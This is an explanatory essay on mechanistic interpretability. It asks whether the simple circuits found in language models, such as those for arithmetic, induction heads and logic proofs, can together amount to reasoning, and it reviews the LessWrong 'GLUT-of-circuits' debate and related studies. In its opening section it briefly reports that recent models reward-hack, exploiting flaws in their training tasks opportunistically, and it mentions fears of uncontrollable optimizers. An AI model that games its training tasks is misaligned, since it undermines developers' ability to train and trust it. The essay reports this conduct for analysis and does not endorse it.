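# Can simple circuits in a language model add up to reasoning?

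## The argument and the terms it uses

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. Interpretability research, which studies how they do this, has found many small, crude mechanisms inside them. For example, one group of components copies a name from earlier in the sentence, and another makes answers with the right last digit more likely when the model adds numbers. Some people infer that the model as a whole must be crude too, however fluent its text. Others reply that crude mechanisms can together produce reasoning that none of them contains, as long as they can pass results to one another, and that human thought arises in much the same way.

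Both positions appear in an exchange on LessWrong, a web forum whose members have long debated AI risk. In early 2026 someone posted a theory there called "GLUT-of-circuits". GLUT stands for giant lookup table, a list that pairs every possible input with an output, so the only computation needed to answer is finding the right entry.

The author wanted to explain why a prediction had gone wrong. If someone had told them in 2019 how capable the systems of 2026 would be, they would have expected "almost uncontrollable optimizers", programs that pursue a goal relentlessly and settle on extreme solutions that follow an instruction literally but defeat its purpose. To the author, the models of early 2026 did not seem to fit that description. They did exploit flaws in their training tasks, which is known as reward hacking, but developers had kept this to a level customers would tolerate. Their misbehaviour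 looked opportunistic, with no larger plan and little effort to hide it afterwards. The author acknowledged the obvious retort, "Just you wait", that relentless optimization is only now developing and the trouble will show by the end of 2026 or in the five years after.

The theory is that a model consists of a huge, table-like collection of circuits. A circuit is a small set of components whose connections carry out an identifiable part of a computation. Each circuit is "depth-limited", meaning that it performs only a short run of operations in sequence (the author roughly estimated how short from the size of GPT-3). The circuits are also composable, meaning that other circuits can use their outputs as inputs, and they correct errors. The network computes them "in superposition", which an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's introduction for lay readers, helps explain.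 Suppose three neurons have average activity of 0.8, 0 and 0.35 on text about cats. Those numbers define a direction in a three-dimensional space, which a researcher can treat as the cat direction. With thousands of neurons, there is room for far more directions than neurons, because directions that are nearly at right angles barely interfere with one another. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) note in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* that researchers commonly assume language models use this room.

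The author relies on superposition to get a table big enough to be interesting. With superposition, the number of circuits can grow faster than the width of the network, and the author cites a proof that this growth is polynomial. The author was not sure that this is enough, because the number of possible histories of the world grows exponentially.

Some of the support for the theory came from the author's impressions of models at work. On hard problems, models often seemed to try one strategy after another and seldom to use the details of a failed attempt in the next. The author expected the current approach to level off at some point, or to improve easily measured abilities while weakening others, and drew hopeful conclusions about alignment. But the author also acknowledged a large gap in the theory, which leaves out chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes and then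 reads back before answering. Long chains allow far more sequential computation than any single circuit does, and the author conceded that this might make the whole theory moot.

A commenter agreed that the description of the circuits was roughly right, but argued that if circuits of this type can produce reasoning, "which apparently they at least sort of can", then the total behaviour may be "very different in kind" from the local behaviour behind it. The commenter thought human brains work in roughly this way, with "janky" mechanisms producing each thought and the thoughts together achieving impressive things. They added that people would be nothing without system 2, the psychologists' name for slow, deliberate thinking. So the two writers largely agree about what is inside a model but disagree about how much one can infer from it.

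The phrase "lookup table" causes some confusion here because other people use it for a claim about behaviour. According to *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict failure better for models than for people. The standard illustration is chmess, a version of chess with altered rules. A collection of circuits might do well or badly at chmess. If the circuits recombine freely, an unfamiliar task may need only a new combination of familiar parts. Grunewald (2023), in *Against LLM Reductionism*, had already objected to the word "just" in sentences such as "models are just lookup tables". He thought the comparison had some truth in it but came with corollaries that are false or far from obvious, such as the claim that models cannot generalise beyond their training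 data.

### How a transformer produces text

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *LLMs and computation complexity*, a speculative post about the limits of such models, uses the prompt "The richest country in North America is the United States of" as an example. The model starts with a fixed vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running record at that token's position that every later component reads from and adds to. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the vector has 12,288 numbers.

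Two types of component add information to the vector. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. At the last position in the prompt, the vector at first holds little more than the word "of". One head may add that "United" and "States" came just before, and another that the sentence is about a country in North America. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") transforms only the information held at a single position. Once the vector combines "United", "States" and "of", the layer can add numbers that make "America" a more likely next word. The head that copied the two words and the part of the MLP layer that responds to them would together form a circuit. A real model uses many more components than this example suggests.

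GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by an MLP layer. Each component takes as input the sum of what the earlier ones have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and "America" should get a much higher probability than "Mexico". A forward pass is one run through all the layers. It produces one token, which the model adds to the prompt before the next pass.

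A language model uses the same number of layers however hard the next token is to predict. The post that supplied the prompt argues from a second prompt, which asks for the result of applying SHA1 to "abc123" 500 times. SHA1 is a standard procedure that scrambles any text into a short code. Each iteration needs the previous result, and nobody knows a shortcut. One iteration takes 80 rounds of scrambling, so 500 take 40,000, and about a hundred layers cannot carry out that many in sequence. The post concludes that language models cannot solve computationally hard problems.

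That follows for a single forward pass. With a chain of thought, the model can write down a partial result and continue from it on the next pass, so the length of the computation depends on how much it writes. It might well make a mistake somewhere in 40,000 rounds, but the model's depth no longer limits the number of steps. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues describe producing more tokens as the mainstream way to give a reasoning model more computation. Their own design instead runs a block of layers repeatedly, which adds steps without writing anything.

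What each component does depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, which produces a base model, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program changes the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Developers then train the base model further, and for problems with checkable answers they often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes many attempts at a problem, such as one in algebra. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one, and the program changes the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version, nothing grades the intermediate steps. But the model comes to write certain steps more often if they tend to lead to right answers, which helps explain why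 the LessWrong author thought RLVR especially good at selecting composable circuits.

### The argument in six premises

The commenter's reply is only a few sentences long and leaves most of its reasoning implicit. Written out, it needs something like the following:

1. The mechanisms inside a language model are simple and local: each does one narrow operation on limited information, without regard to the whole task.
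2. These mechanisms are composable, so that one can use what another has produced.
3. Training selects mechanisms that fit together, and their combinations therefore do useful work.
4. The errors of the individual mechanisms do not swamp the result.
5. A whole can have properties that none of its parts has.
6. In a language model, those properties amount to reasoning: reaching a conclusion by linked intermediate steps, each of which is an input to the next.

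The conclusion is that a model can reason even though no single part of it does. If so, we learn little about what the whole model can do by finding another crude circuit.

The comparison with people supports the argument but is not one of its six premises. Nearly everyone accepts that human beings reason and that neurons do not. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives the example of someone predicting where a tiger will pounce. Neural circuits turn general facts about tigers into a likely trajectory, and synapses and neurotransmitters implement those circuits. To the person, it just feels like having thought about it. The example supports the fifth premise by showing that a whole can reason even though its smallest parts do not. It does not show that a language model's circuits fit together as neurons do. The six premises could still be true if the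 comparison turned out to be a poor one.

The first four premises are empirical, and experiments on models could overturn any of them. One premise is that a model's parts are simple. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, which presents its claim as a deliberately strong hypothesis, defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" that the model has learned in training, such as a piece of arithmetic or a lookup. Refuting the premise would require finding a different kind of mechanism, such as a general search procedure that a model uses both to plan a route and to prove a theorem. Such a discovery would be a problem for the argument even if the model reasoned well, because the reasoning would come from one sophisticated part rather than many simple ones.

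Every component of the model reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so circuits can share results there, but composability could still fail if circuits left their results in forms that no other circuit could read. Where the sharing happens also depends on what "circuit" means. When asked about this in the comments, the LessWrong author explained that they mostly thought of a whole forward pass as one circuit, with tokens as its output. Interpretability researchers usually mean a few components within a pass. These smaller circuits can pass results through the residual stream before the model outputs a token, so evidence for one type of composition is not necessarily evidence for the other.

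A commenter in the same discussion compared circuits to logic gates, which can make up any program if somebody wires them correctly. Simple parts are therefore no obstacle in principle, but a given collection of gates may not compute anything, so the argument needs a premise about training to explain the wiring. Someone who rejects the premise would say that training strengthens each circuit for its own contribution to predicting the next token, and that the resulting shortcuts work together only on familiar inputs. People who accept the premise disagree about when the selection happens. One reader predicted that base models would show it before any reinforcement learning, and the author agreed only in part.

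Errors could grow with every step, and superposition is one specific source of them. *Circuits in superposition 2* analyses a mathematical construction in which many circuits share one network. Signals from active circuits leak into idle ones, and in the next layer the leak returns to the active circuits as noise. The biggest errors therefore appear only from the second layer on, so reducing them is unnecessary in a network with a single computational layer. Showing that such noise grows faster in real models than it is removed would refute the fourth premise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report evidence of error correction specific to particular features, which points the other way.

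The claim that a whole can have properties its parts lack is conceptual, and hardly anyone denies its weakest form. For example, a heap of sand has a slope, though a single grain does not. A critic can still deny that the whole differs in kind from its parts. On that view, a long chain of heuristics is just a lot of heuristics, and calling it "reasoning" overstates what it is. Measuring a model won't settle this disagreement until the two sides agree on what a difference in kind would be.

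The sixth premise is partly conceptual and partly empirical. Under the definition of reasoning above, researchers can change an intermediate step and see whether the conclusion changes too. If it doesn't, the conclusion did not depend on that step. In a reply to the bag-of-heuristics post, one reader said that models with a chain of thought pass this test and "do actual reasoning", though much of their work is still heuristic. But a critic may also reject the definition and require more than linked steps. *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a philosophical paper, suggests one possible requirement. It argues that training preserves the statistical structure of text but loses the relations between statements and their evidence. Someone who thinks reasoning requires those relations could accept every experimental result about circuits and still say that language models do not reason.

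## How simple the known circuits are

The first premise of the argument is that the mechanisms inside a language model are simple and local. To test it, researchers pick a narrow behaviour, look for the circuit that produces it and try to work out what each component does. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022, some attention heads detect which name occurs twice, and others copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

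### How researchers test a circuit

A circuit should be faithful, complete and minimal. It is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour without help from the other components. It is complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task, including backups that become active only when another component fails. It is minimal if it contains no unnecessary components.

Researchers check these properties by interfering with the computation. Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative, such as zeros or the component's average output over many prompts. Patching replaces it with the same component's output on a different prompt. Suppose a model correctly completes "226 - 68 =" with 158. A researcher runs it on "21 + 17 =" and stores every component's output, then runs the subtraction again with one stored output swapped in. If 158 becomes less likely and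 38 more likely, that component carries information the answer depends on. If nothing changes, either the component is irrelevant or another one has compensated for it.

To test a circuit's faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how well the model still performs. The usual score is (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing), where "nothing" is the performance with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model.

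The intact model may not rely on a circuit even if the circuit scores perfectly, because other components may be able to do the same job. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore also measures necessity, which is how much performance drops when researchers patch only the circuit. A circuit can also score well by being right where the model is wrong. If a model answers 54 to 7 × 8, a circuit that answers 56 does not explain the model's answer. To avoid this problem, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares the circuit's choice with the model's, even when the model is wrong.

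### Arithmetic by rough votes

Arithmetic is a useful test of the premise because a model could either learn a general procedure, like column addition, or memorise the answers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found neither in four pretrained models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models no extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt contained two numbers, each small enough to be a single token, and one of the four basic operators.

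In Llama3-8B, their main focus, the researchers used patching to find a circuit with very few attention heads. Three heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, one item each. Six heads in total are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needs 20. From layer 16 of 32 onwards, the MLP layers do most of the computation that turns the copied information into an answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average output, the circuit scored 0.96 for faithfulness.

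They then looked inside the MLP layers at individual neurons. A neuron responds to some pattern in the vector it receives and, when active, adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream. Most neurons turned out to be unimportant for arithmetic. For each operator, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness, which makes 3,200 across the 16 later layers. The researchers plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the prompt and found several recognisable types of rule:

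- Range: the neuron responds when a number or the result lies in some interval, such as results from 150 to 180.
- Remainder: it responds when a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, for example when the result is divisible by 8.
- Digit pattern: it responds to certain digits in certain places, such as a 6 in the tens place of the result.
- Equal numbers: it responds when the two numbers are the same. In subtraction, such a neuron promotes the answer 0.
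- Several results: in division only, it promotes a few unrelated answers.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type. The standard for a match was fairly loose, requiring a 60% overlap between the prompts that a rule should pick out and those on which the neuron contributed most.

None of these neurons can do subtraction. Each one slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the model picks the answer with the highest total. In the case of 226 − 68, a neuron for results from 150 to 180 raises the scores of 31 numbers. A neuron for results ending in 8 raises the scores of only three of those, 158, 168 and 178. If a third neuron raises the scores of results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, then 158 is the only number that fits all three rules.

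These three rules are only an illustration. The real model adds up many more votes, and many of its neurons follow their rules imperfectly.

If this account is right, removing one type of neuron should mainly hurt accuracy on the prompts that fit its rule, and Nikankin and colleagues found that it did. Accuracy on those prompts fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and fell less on other prompts. It did not collapse, because other types of neuron also supported each answer. Removing neurons of several types that all matched a given prompt did far more damage. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

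The votes also help explain the model's errors. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but those neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. The faithfulness score of 0.96 is less informative about errors, because the researchers calculated it only on prompts that the model answered correctly.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar division of labour in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the first path only has to narrow the sum to a range of ten for the two paths together to give 95.

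### Heuristic or algorithm?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe addition differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix. This is roughly a set of clock faces with different numbers of positions, plus a measure of the number's size. To add 36 and 59 on a face with ten positions, where each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, the number 36 sits at 216 degrees (the position of 6) and 59 at 324 degrees (the position of 9). The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. A face with a hundred positions gives 95 in the same way. A network can do this with the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which uses only the coordinates of the two numbers, so it doesn't need stored sums.

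The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. We would expect to find a neuron that responds to results ending in 5 at the point where a model reads an answer off the ten-position clock. Nikankin and colleagues took a similar view of earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, who had found wave-like number features in models doing addition. Nikankin's group accepted the features but thought they were only part of the mechanism, because many heuristics build on them.

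The clock method is an algorithm in the sense that one rule covers every pair of numbers, which shows that a simple mechanism need not be crude. But these models do not carry it out reliably. On Nikankin and colleagues' addition prompts, with numbers up to 300, GPT-J was right 23% of the time and Pythia-6.9B 30%, so "noisy algorithm" may be the best description. The first premise holds either way, because turning a clock hand is still one narrow operation on limited information. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter recalled that a trigonometric circuit for a related task, modular addition, fits into a transformer with a single layer.

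### How shallow a circuit is

The LessWrong author called circuits "depth-limited", and *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines depth exactly. It breaks a network's computation into elementary operations, each of which takes at most two numbers. The depth is the length of the longest chain in which every operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can run side by side do not add to it. Summing four numbers, for example, takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the two results. Summing n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. A neuron with four inputs therefore needs four steps: one to multiply the inputs by their weights, two to add the products and one to apply the activation function.

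Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as that of the shallowest computation of reasonable size that gives the same outputs. Finding that computation is usually intractable, so they calculate an upper bound on the depth from the network as it is.

The LessWrong author's estimate for GPT-3 rests on the same idea. The model's vectors have 12,288 numbers, and log₂ 12,288 is about 13.6, so each matrix multiplication takes 13 or 14 steps. Suppose a layer performs five of them in sequence at 14 steps each. Converting attention scores into proportions requires a sum over up to 2,048 tokens, which adds 11 steps. The total is 81 steps per layer, or 7,776 for all 96 layers. This figure leaves out normalisation and other small operations, but it is of the same order as the bounds that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 4,490 for the smallest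 to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the prompt length adds only 20 steps to the largest model's bound.

Most of the several thousand steps in GPT-3's forward pass go into adding up long lists of numbers. By the same count, a single neuron takes 16 steps: one to multiply, 14 to add and one for the activation function. A heuristic that consists of one neuron is therefore very shallow compared with the whole pass. Neurons in the same layer cannot use one another's results, so a forward pass can chain at most 96 of them.

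A circuit may use only part of the depth available to it. One commenter objected that the LessWrong estimate treats each circuit as if it could use the entire network. The commenter expected circuits to be much shorter than a forward pass, with many running in series and each one's output determining which runs next. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* notes that a standard transformer's depth is proportional to its number of layers, but that a model may not make full use of them. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that layers in the second half of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models contribute much less than those in the first half.

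### Why a model cannot be a lookup table

The definition of depth requires "reasonable size" in order to exclude lookup tables. Any function becomes shallow if a table lists the answer to every possible input, but the table grows exponentially with input length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, it would need 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, or about 10¹¹. A language model therefore can't be a literal lookup table for prompts of that length, so it has to treat a great many different prompts alike.

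A model could still use a small table for a small task. One with eight billion weights could conceivably memorise the sums of all 90,601 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 300. Llama3-8B appears not to do this. It relies on about 3,200 neurons for addition, far fewer than the number of sums, and each neuron typically responds to a whole class of sums.

The LessWrong author relied on superposition to make the table of circuits large enough. The number of features a network can represent in superposition can grow exponentially with its width, but computing with them is harder. *Circuits in superposition 2* uses the term "computation in superposition" for when a network represents features this way and also performs more computations with them than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) proves that this is possible if few features are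 active at once. In its construction, a network of width d can imitate a sparse circuit of width roughly d^1.5, which is the polynomial growth that the LessWrong author cited. For a network of GPT-3's width, the imitated circuit would be about 1.4 million wide, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

A simpler construction shows where the limit comes from. *Ping pong computation in superposition* assumes that exactly one circuit is active on each forward pass. A network of width slightly more than D can then hold D²/d² circuits of width d without error. If D is 12,288 and d is 16, that is 589,824 circuits, compared with 768 if they were placed side by side. But each small circuit has d² weights per layer, so together they have D² per layer, as many as a network of width D. Superposition lets a network hold more circuits than its neurons would otherwise allow, but the number of weights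 still limits how many fit. A commenter made this point to the LessWrong author, who they thought was "wildly overestimating" how much computation in superposition is possible.

These proofs are also about networks whose weights a mathematician has chosen. They show that a network could hold many more circuits than it has neurons, but not whether training produces such networks.

### Is everything a heuristic?

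The bag-of-heuristics post extends this account from arithmetic to everything a model does. It claims that a model consists entirely of simple functions whose outputs feed into one another. One reader objected that this explains nothing, because any computation fits the description. Every forward pass is a long series of additions, multiplications and other simple functions, so the hypothesis could be true whether the model reasons very well or not at all.

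The post's author had already conceded much of this, writing that with an unlimited number of heuristics, the theory is consistent with every prediction about future systems. The author thought the testable part was the further claim that people would be able to understand the heuristics once they had found them. The reader replied that this doesn't follow, because a computer is hard to understand even though it is made of logic gates that are easy to understand. The author was more optimistic, partly because AI tools could help interpret the heuristics and partly because people might not have to understand so many at once. The author also argued that the heuristics should at least be easier to understand than the original model.

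Another participant suggested turning the intuition into a proper hypothesis by setting limits on each heuristic. For example, a heuristic could be required to depend on fewer than five earlier ones, pass on no more than 30 bits of information, or have fewer than five different uses across the data. The author agreed that such limits would make the hypothesis stronger but preferred to do more experiments before committing to any.

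The first reader's objection applies to the general hypothesis but not to the arithmetic study, which tests a constrained version of it. Nikankin and colleagues listed the types of rule, set a standard for matching neurons to them, and made predictions that could have failed about which prompts the model would do worse on when they removed a type. Evidence of this quality exists for only a few narrow tasks.

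### How well circuit findings hold up

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Shi and colleagues (2024), among others, as showing that many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. Another 2024 study found that the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 can fail systematically on some ordinary inputs.

Circuits can also depend heavily on the examples researchers use to find them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this on the name-copying task. A circuit with 5% of GPT-2's connections, found by one automated method on sentences about two people, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. The first score is so low that the result may be evidence against the method more than against the idea of a circuit.

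Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different are different mechanisms. Their main task was copying. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. Yet connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same group of tokens also gave different circuits that did the same job.

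The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to use two separate mechanisms, which the tests successfully distinguished. So the negative result probably isn't due to insensitive tests, at least for this task and these small models. The result suggests that a published circuit is often one of several adequate descriptions of a mechanism. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had similarly found, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, that individual components changed over 300 billion tokens of training while the overall algorithm stayed stable.

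More worryingly, most studies keep every outgoing connection of a circuit's components when they score it, including connections that are not part of the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The arithmetic circuit's score of 0.96 comes from this more generous kind of test, because Nikankin and colleagues ablated whole components. Their experiments on individual neurons are better evidence, because removing specific neurons caused the damage they predicted.

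Researchers are also more likely to find simple mechanisms, both because these are easier to recognise than complicated ones, as the bag-of-heuristics post acknowledges, and because researchers tend to choose tasks with short prompts and one-word answers. Finding a general search procedure would refute the first premise, but one might never show up in subtraction or name-copying. Researchers also invent the categories they use to classify neurons. Nikankin and colleagues could see no clear pattern in the important neurons that their procedure failed to classify, about 9% of the total. Those neurons may follow rules that nobody has thought of, or they may do something that isn't a simple rule.

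## How circuits combine within one forward pass

The arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found mostly work in parallel, each contributing to the answer without using another's output. But the second premise of the argument requires that one circuit be able to take another's result as its input, just as someone working out the capital of the state containing Dallas must first work out that the state is Texas.

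Within a forward pass, circuits pass their results along through the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever a component adds to it stays available to all later layers unless another component removes it. An attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of the stream, which can have tens of thousands in large models, so different heads can easily write in different directions without interfering with one another.

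Two components can therefore communicate even if many layers lie between them. Researchers measure how strongly they are connected by multiplying the earlier component's output matrix by the later component's input matrix. If the product is close to zero, the earlier component's output has little direct effect on the later one. Elhage and colleagues call these products "virtual weights" because they act like direct connections between layers.

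Many neurons share the stream's limited space, though. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a model with 50 layers, 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream and another 100 per dimension have yet to read from it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by reading a piece of information and writing its negative. A result may therefore be erased before a later circuit can use it.

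### Three ways for one head to use another

An attention head has to settle two things: which positions to copy from, and what to copy. At each position i, it multiplies the residual stream x_i by three matrices that it learned in training. This gives three short vectors:

- the query, q_i = W_Q x_i
- the key, k_i = W_K x_i
- the value, v_i = W_V x_i

The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head pays to that key's position. If A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, the head's output at position i is

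W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j

where W_O is a fourth learned matrix. In words, the head averages the values in proportion to its attention and writes the result to the current position.

In the first layer, x_i contains little more than the token itself. In later layers it also contains what earlier components have added, so an earlier head can influence a later one in three ways. In query composition, the earlier head's output changes what the later head searches for. In key composition, it changes which positions match the search. In value composition, it changes what the later head copies from the position it finds.

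Value composition chains two copying operations into one. If two heads in different layers each copy from the previous token, together they copy from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. One head that finds the previous clause and another that finds a clause's subject could together find the subject of the previous clause. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. Query and key composition are more powerful, because they let the output of one head affect where a later head copies from.

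### Induction heads

The clearest example of key composition comes from very small models. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. They found that a model with one layer amounts to a large table of patterns involving three tokens. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the model may raise the probability of "mind".

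A head can't set the entries in this table independently. Its attention depends on the first two tokens of a three-token pattern, while its effect on the prediction depends on the first and third. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often found such errors.

In models with two layers, they found induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later has the word "Aunt" again. The model then predicts "Sally", as follows:

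1. At "Sally", a head in the first layer copies information from the token immediately before. The residual stream at "Sally" now contains a record that the preceding token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", a head in the second layer produces a query that matches any position where the preceding token was "Aunt". The key at "Sally" includes the record from the first step, so it matches.
3. The second head attends to "Sally" and copies it, which makes "Sally" a more likely next token.

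Neither head could do this alone. The first only copies "Aunt" one position forward, before the second "Aunt" has appeared. Without the first head's output, the second head could match the second "Aunt" with the first, but it would then copy "Aunt". The first head must also be in an earlier layer, because heads in the same layer run at the same time and can't use one another's output. A one-layer model can imitate the behaviour to some extent by copying earlier words that often follow "Aunt", but only if it has learned which words those are.

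An induction head doesn't depend on such knowledge, because it matches every token with an earlier copy in the same way. To test this, the researchers repeated a sequence of random tokens three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs. A lookup table would need a separate entry for every pair it could continue, while two heads in sequence can handle all of them. Elhage and colleagues write that two-layer models become "something much more like a computer program running an algorithm".

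However, most of the two-layer model the researchers analyzed still worked as a lookup table. Only one head in the first layer had a substantial influence on heads in the second, and it acted only through their keys. When the researchers removed the effects of value composition, performance hardly changed. They report that large models also form many induction heads in the same way. But the analysis leaves out MLP layers, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

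### A logic problem in four steps

Hong and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, studied a task closer to reasoning than repeating a name is. In this small logic problem, a model has to combine several pieces of information before it writes anything. A typical prompt gives two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts: A is true, B is false and D is true. It ends with a question about the truth value of C. After seeing a few worked examples, the models write a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, "A is true". To get even the first token right, a model must find the rule about C, then the facts about A and B, and then choose the fact that determines the value of C. When a model got an "or" problem wrong, its first token was always wrong, so the researchers could focus on the forward pass that produces that token.

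They compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the question. If the question is about E instead of C, the proof should start with D instead of A. The researchers patched one attention head at a time with its output from the other prompt and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the other answer. In Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, a small number of heads had large effects, while most MLP layers had very little. The important heads fell into four groups:

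| Group | Layer of a typical head | Where the typical head attends |
|---|---|---|
| Rule locating | 19 | From the variable in the question to the conclusion of the rule about it (over 85% of its attention) |
| Rule moving | 23 | From the colon before the answer back to the variable in the question (about 50%) |
| Fact processing | 26 | From the colon to the sentence that states the relevant fact (about 60%) |
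| Decision | 30 | From the colon to the token that the model should write first (about 80%) |

Hong and colleagues then patched the queries, keys and values of these heads separately. The rule-moving head was sensitive only to changes in its values. It copies from the same place whatever the question is, but the content it copies depends on what the rule-locating head wrote there. This is value composition. The fact-processing and decision heads were sensitive to changes in their queries, because what they attend to depends on the output of earlier heads. This is query composition. The order of the layers also roughly matches a sequence of steps, although the first two groups overlap, with one rule-moving head in layer 20 and one rule-locating head in layer 23.

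The researchers found the same four groups in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B. The larger Gemma model also has heads for the logical operator ("and" or "or") and seems to do slightly more of the work in parallel. None of the models is very reliable. Mistral-7B got 70% of the "or" proofs right and Gemma-2-9B about 83%, while Gemma-2-27B scored 86% on a set that included "and" problems.

For comparison, Hong and colleagues trained small three-layer models on this problem alone. The models got almost every proof right but mixed the steps together instead of using a separate group of heads for each. A model can evidently solve the problem without neatly separable circuits, so even if researchers don't find such circuits on another task, the model may still be combining information in several steps.

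### From Dallas to Austin

The prompt contains everything needed for the logic problem. Chaining facts stored in its weights may be harder for a model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, also examined how it completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answers "Austin". It could first identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

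The researchers used a replacement model, a copy of Claude in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons in the MLP layers. Features are easier to interpret than neurons because many respond to a single recognisable concept. The researchers traced which features influenced which others on this prompt and grouped those with related meanings. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which then combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin".

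The trace describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude itself. They suppressed each group of features in turn by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The model therefore uses partly separate mechanisms to identify the state and to prepare to name a capital, and combines their results to produce the answer.

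In the most direct test, the researchers changed the intermediate result. They ran a similar prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. They then reran the Dallas prompt with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated, and the model answered "Sacramento". The part of the model that finds the capital can therefore use a state that the prompt's first step did not supply, as we should expect if the circuits are composable.

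Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that runs alongside the two-step path. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model took both steps, even if other experiments show that it can.

The researchers say that their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. These examples prove that such mechanisms exist but are little evidence of how common they are. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to one position and not another. This means it misses query and key composition, which are essential to the logic circuit and to induction heads.

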